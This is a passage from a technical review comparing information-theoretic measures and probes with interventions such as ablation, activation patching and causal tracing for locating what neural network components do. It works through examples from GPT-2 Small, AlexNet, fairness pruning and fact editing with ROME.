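To find out whether a model needs a layer to produce its output, researchers have to alter something inside the model and see how the output changes. The layer's entropy and the quality of its embeddings don't show this. These experiments can reveal that the model doesn't need a part that information measures highlight, or that it does need a part they miss.

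A neuron can hold information that makes no difference to the output, like the unused copy of C in the three-bit program. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, also describe the opposite case, in which a value has no information about a message but affects how much the output has. Suppose the message M is a fair bit, and W is equally likely to be 0 or −2 and independent of M, so it has no information about M. An output neuron returns M + W if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The output equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2, so it has 0.311 bits of information about M. If an experimenter removes W, the output always equals M and has the full bit.

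W at least contains information about the output. A neuron whose value is constant contains none, but the output can still depend on it, just as a program tree's output can depend on a constant in the tree.

### What replaces the disabled neuron's value?

A neuron in a running network always has some value, so disabling it means replacing that value with another. Researchers commonly use zero, the neuron's average, a random value, or the neuron's value on another input.

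The choice can determine the result. Suppose A is a fair bit and a network must output A. In one network, the output neuron receives A and a neuron that is always 1, and it fires if their sum is above 1.5. In another, it receives two copies of A and fires if their sum is above 0.75. The table shows how often the output is wrong after an experimenter replaces the constant neuron or one of the copies.

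| Replacement | Neuron that is always 1 | One of two copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 0% |
| Its average | 0% | 0% |
| A random bit | 25% | 25% |
| Its value on another random input | 0% | 25% |

Replacing a neuron's value with zero makes the constant neuron seem vital and the copy useless, while using values from other inputs reverses this result. Zeroing tests whether the output depends on the neuron's usual level, whereas using a value from another input tests whether it depends on how the neuron varies. Entropy and mutual information describe only variation, so the last row is the fairest comparison for them. The third row shows that noise in a neuron that carries no information can disrupt the output, as Hintze and Adami warned.

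Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take two prompts with opposite answers, x and x′, on which a neuron has the values a(x) and a(x′), with midpoint m. Replacing the neuron's value on x with v then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the value from the other prompt. If a neuron is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart, setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal, and +2 on the false one, which exaggerates it. The dose is undefined for a neuron that is always 1, because a(x′) − a(x) is zero.

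### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which leads to a different answer.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one activation with its value from the first. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the clean answer.

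Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. In the network with two copies of A, let A be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching one clean copy into the corrupted run restores the output to 1, but patching one corrupted copy into the clean run changes nothing, so the copy seems decisive in the first test and dispensable in the second. If the output neuron's threshold were 1.5, only the second patch would change the output.

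In one case, a neuron's information about the output guarantees that patching the neuron can change the output. Suppose a layer's values determine the output, and one neuron still provides information about the output when the values of all the other neurons in the layer are known. Then some pair of inputs gives the other neurons the same values but gives this neuron different values and leads to different outputs. Patching this neuron's value from the first run into the second makes the second run's layer identical to the first's, so the second run's output changes to match.

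The reverse is not true, because patching one copy of A can change the output even though neither copy adds information to the other. The guarantee is also of little use in wide layers, where a single neuron usually adds no information beyond what the other neurons carry.

### Compensation by later layers

Knockouts can underestimate a part's role because other parts make up for its loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a well-known example in GPT-2 Small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual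 effects.

To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of removing each head grew once the three main heads were gone. This score ranked a backup above an unrelated head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the three main heads in particular.

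They also prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part. The two can have the same activations, the same influence on small changes in the output, and the same lack of effect when removed alone. Information measures calculated from those activations could not distinguish them either.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating parts are already active in the intact model. They had four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons by different amounts and measured 81 later components. The contributions of 68 components to the verdict changed in proportion to the size of the change, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main neurons' signal. Most of these opposing components already worked against the correct verdict in the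 intact model, so weakening the main signal also weakened the opposition. This would look like a backup switching on to someone who only deleted the neurons completely.

The proportional response is good evidence against a switch in these components, since lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between. It is weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and 13 of the 81 had no reliable slope.

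Layers also counteract each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to each token. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect was absent early in training and grew later. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. A measurement at a single layer can therefore detect content that the next layer partly removes.

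Compensation is less reliable for early layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance sometimes dropped immediately and recovered in later layers, but in one model, TabPFN(2.5), it typically did not recover after changes to early layers. *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman, 2017) found a similar contrast in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images.

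| Layer that lost half its incoming weights | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 26.9% |
| Second | 60.7% |
| Third, fourth or fifth | At least 70.8% |

AlexNet's first layer is fragile, unlike the parts of Langdon's program trees far from the output, where disruptions mostly disappear. A disrupted tree node affects only one path, whereas damage to AlexNet's first layer alters the input to everything after it. The first layer's fragility therefore doesn't show that it computes the answer. Spreading information over many parts doesn't always protect a network either, since Bohm and colleagues' more complicated evolved brains were more vulnerable to mutations.

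### Do information flows predict the effect of removing connections?

In 2021, Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether M-information flow could identify connections worth changing. They trained small networks on biased data and tracked two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute. In census data, for example, the label was whether a person earned over $50,000 and the attribute was the person's sex.

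They scored each connection by multiplying the flow at its source neuron by the connection's absolute weight. They then removed one connection at a time and measured the change in accuracy, or in how much the output revealed about the attribute. The table gives the correlations between the scores and these changes across 100 trained networks of each kind. Negative values mean that removing connections with higher scores tended to cause larger drops.

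| Network | Label flow and accuracy, by layer | Attribute flow and bias, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, one hidden layer | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census data, one hidden layer | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census data, two hidden layers | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, five hidden layers | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, 0.03, 0.12 |

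Venkatesh and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. For single connections, that answer holds only in the smaller networks and mostly in their earlier layers. They attribute the weak results in the last layers to the use of two output neurons that give the same yes-or-no answer, since removing one connection affects only one of them. They suggest that a single connection matters too little in the digit network.

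Measurement error may also have contributed to the digit results. For that network, the researchers used a fast estimate based on correlations, which had given erratic results on the artificial data. The flow score also includes the connection's weight, and removing a large weight tends to have a larger effect than removing a small one, whatever the neuron encodes. Some of the agreement in the smaller networks may therefore have little to do with information.

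The flows were more useful for choosing groups of connections. On the artificial data, gradually weakening connections with a high ratio of attribute flow to label flow reduced bias by almost ten percentage points and accuracy by two. In the smaller census network, this strategy gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than weakening random connections. Hintze and Adami's knockout regression on their digit networks likewise found a real but incomplete link between relay information and damage.

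### Probes compared with interventions

More recent studies have compared interventions with probes, which measure usable information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. These models represent an image by many tokens, one per image region, and compute their prediction from a separate summary token. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens could change the predicted count, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, probes decoded the count well from the same tokens, but patching them had little effect.

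In the study's explanation, attention gradually moves the count to the summary token. Early on, each object contributes to a total that no single token contains. By the end, the object tokens contain the total, but attention no longer passes it on.

A powerful probe may succeed at every layer and so fail to locate the computation. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe with access to a layer's full activity distinguished the study's tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B. A probe restricted to a single direction was informative mainly in layers 0 to 15. Changing the activity along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5, where the restricted probe also distinguished the tasks perfectly. The restricted probe narrowed the range of layers, but only the intervention singled out one.

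*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activity into many features. Removing features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features changed what the probe read but not the model's behavior.

Some negative results of this kind come from faulty interventions. Researchers often remove the direction a probe found and, if the output doesn't change, conclude that the model didn't need the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after each removal, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case because the information had survived in other directions. When Jiang removed the information more thoroughly, by repeatedly finding and deleting readable directions, most of the task performance turned out to depend on parts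 that had seemed irrelevant. As a control, Jiang deleted random sets of directions of the same size.

In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, the layer where a variable was easiest to read differed from the layer where deleting it did the most damage, even with the more thorough removal. That removal deletes only what linear probes can find.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

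Interventions can also give conflicting results. In 2023, researchers developing ways to change single facts in language models chose which layers to edit partly by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Space Needle" in a sentence about its city, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores activations from the run without noise and measures how much of the answer's lost probability returns.

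Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this practice on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they traced the feed-forward parts of the layers and then edited different layers with ROME, which changes one weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most layers.

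| Used to predict the success of an edit | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The choice of layer probably predicts success so well mainly because the last layer is an exception. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

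An edit in one layer may override information that the model builds up in others. Because tracing is used to find activations that can restore an answer in a damaged run, and editing to find weights that can be changed to impose a new answer, a result from one method neither confirms nor refutes a result from the other.

### Where fine-tuning changes a model and where the task depends on it

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) are the ones the task depends on. They fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on six data sets for classifying sentiment, answering questions and translating.

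They measured how much each head's attention distribution had changed and averaged the result by layer. To find the parts responsible for performance, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every connection without running each patch. It multiplies the change in an activation between a clean and a corrupted input by the sensitivity of the output to that activation. They then took the 400 highest-ranked connections and added up their scores by layer.

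To compare the two patterns, they divided the entropy of each distribution over layers by its maximum, so that 1 means an even spread and 0 means everything is in one layer. This normalized entropy was 0.40 to 0.74 for the attribution scores and consistently higher for the attention changes. The layers whose attention changed most were often not those with the highest attribution scores.

In a 16-layer model, 0.40 corresponds to an even spread over about three layers and 0.74 to one over about eight, so the attribution scores were not always very concentrated. They may also have looked more concentrated than they were because they covered only the top 400 connections, while the attention measure included every head.

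Attribution patching is an approximation, so Li and colleagues checked it with real patches. Corrupting the 400 top-ranked connections reduced performance by 79% to 86%, while corrupting 400 random connections reduced it by 44% to 67%. The top-ranked connections clearly mattered more, but the large effect of the random ones suggests that the task depends on much more than the top 400.

The mismatch with attention is not surprising, because a head can be essential before and after fine-tuning without changing, or change a lot without affecting the answer. The comparison is therefore evidence against using the amount of change to find important layers. The study did not calculate measures of information about the output, so the comparison is not evidence against them.

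### Which disagreements are errors?

A disagreement is a measurement error if it would disappear with exact probabilities and interventions that change only what the experimenter intends. Jiang's incomplete removals are the clearest case. Poor flow estimates may partly explain the weak result in Venkatesh and colleagues' digit network, and the cut-off at 400 connections may exaggerate the contrast that Li and colleagues found.

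Better estimates would not remove other disagreements. The unused copy of C would still hold information that the program does not use. The object tokens in the counting models would still not matter after attention has stopped reading them, and tracing would still not predict where an edit works.

Compensation is another case where the flow measures and the experiments measure different things. Removing the three main heads in GPT-2 Small correctly shows that the model largely works without them, but not how much they contribute in the intact model. Measuring the effect of the removal more precisely would not show this either.
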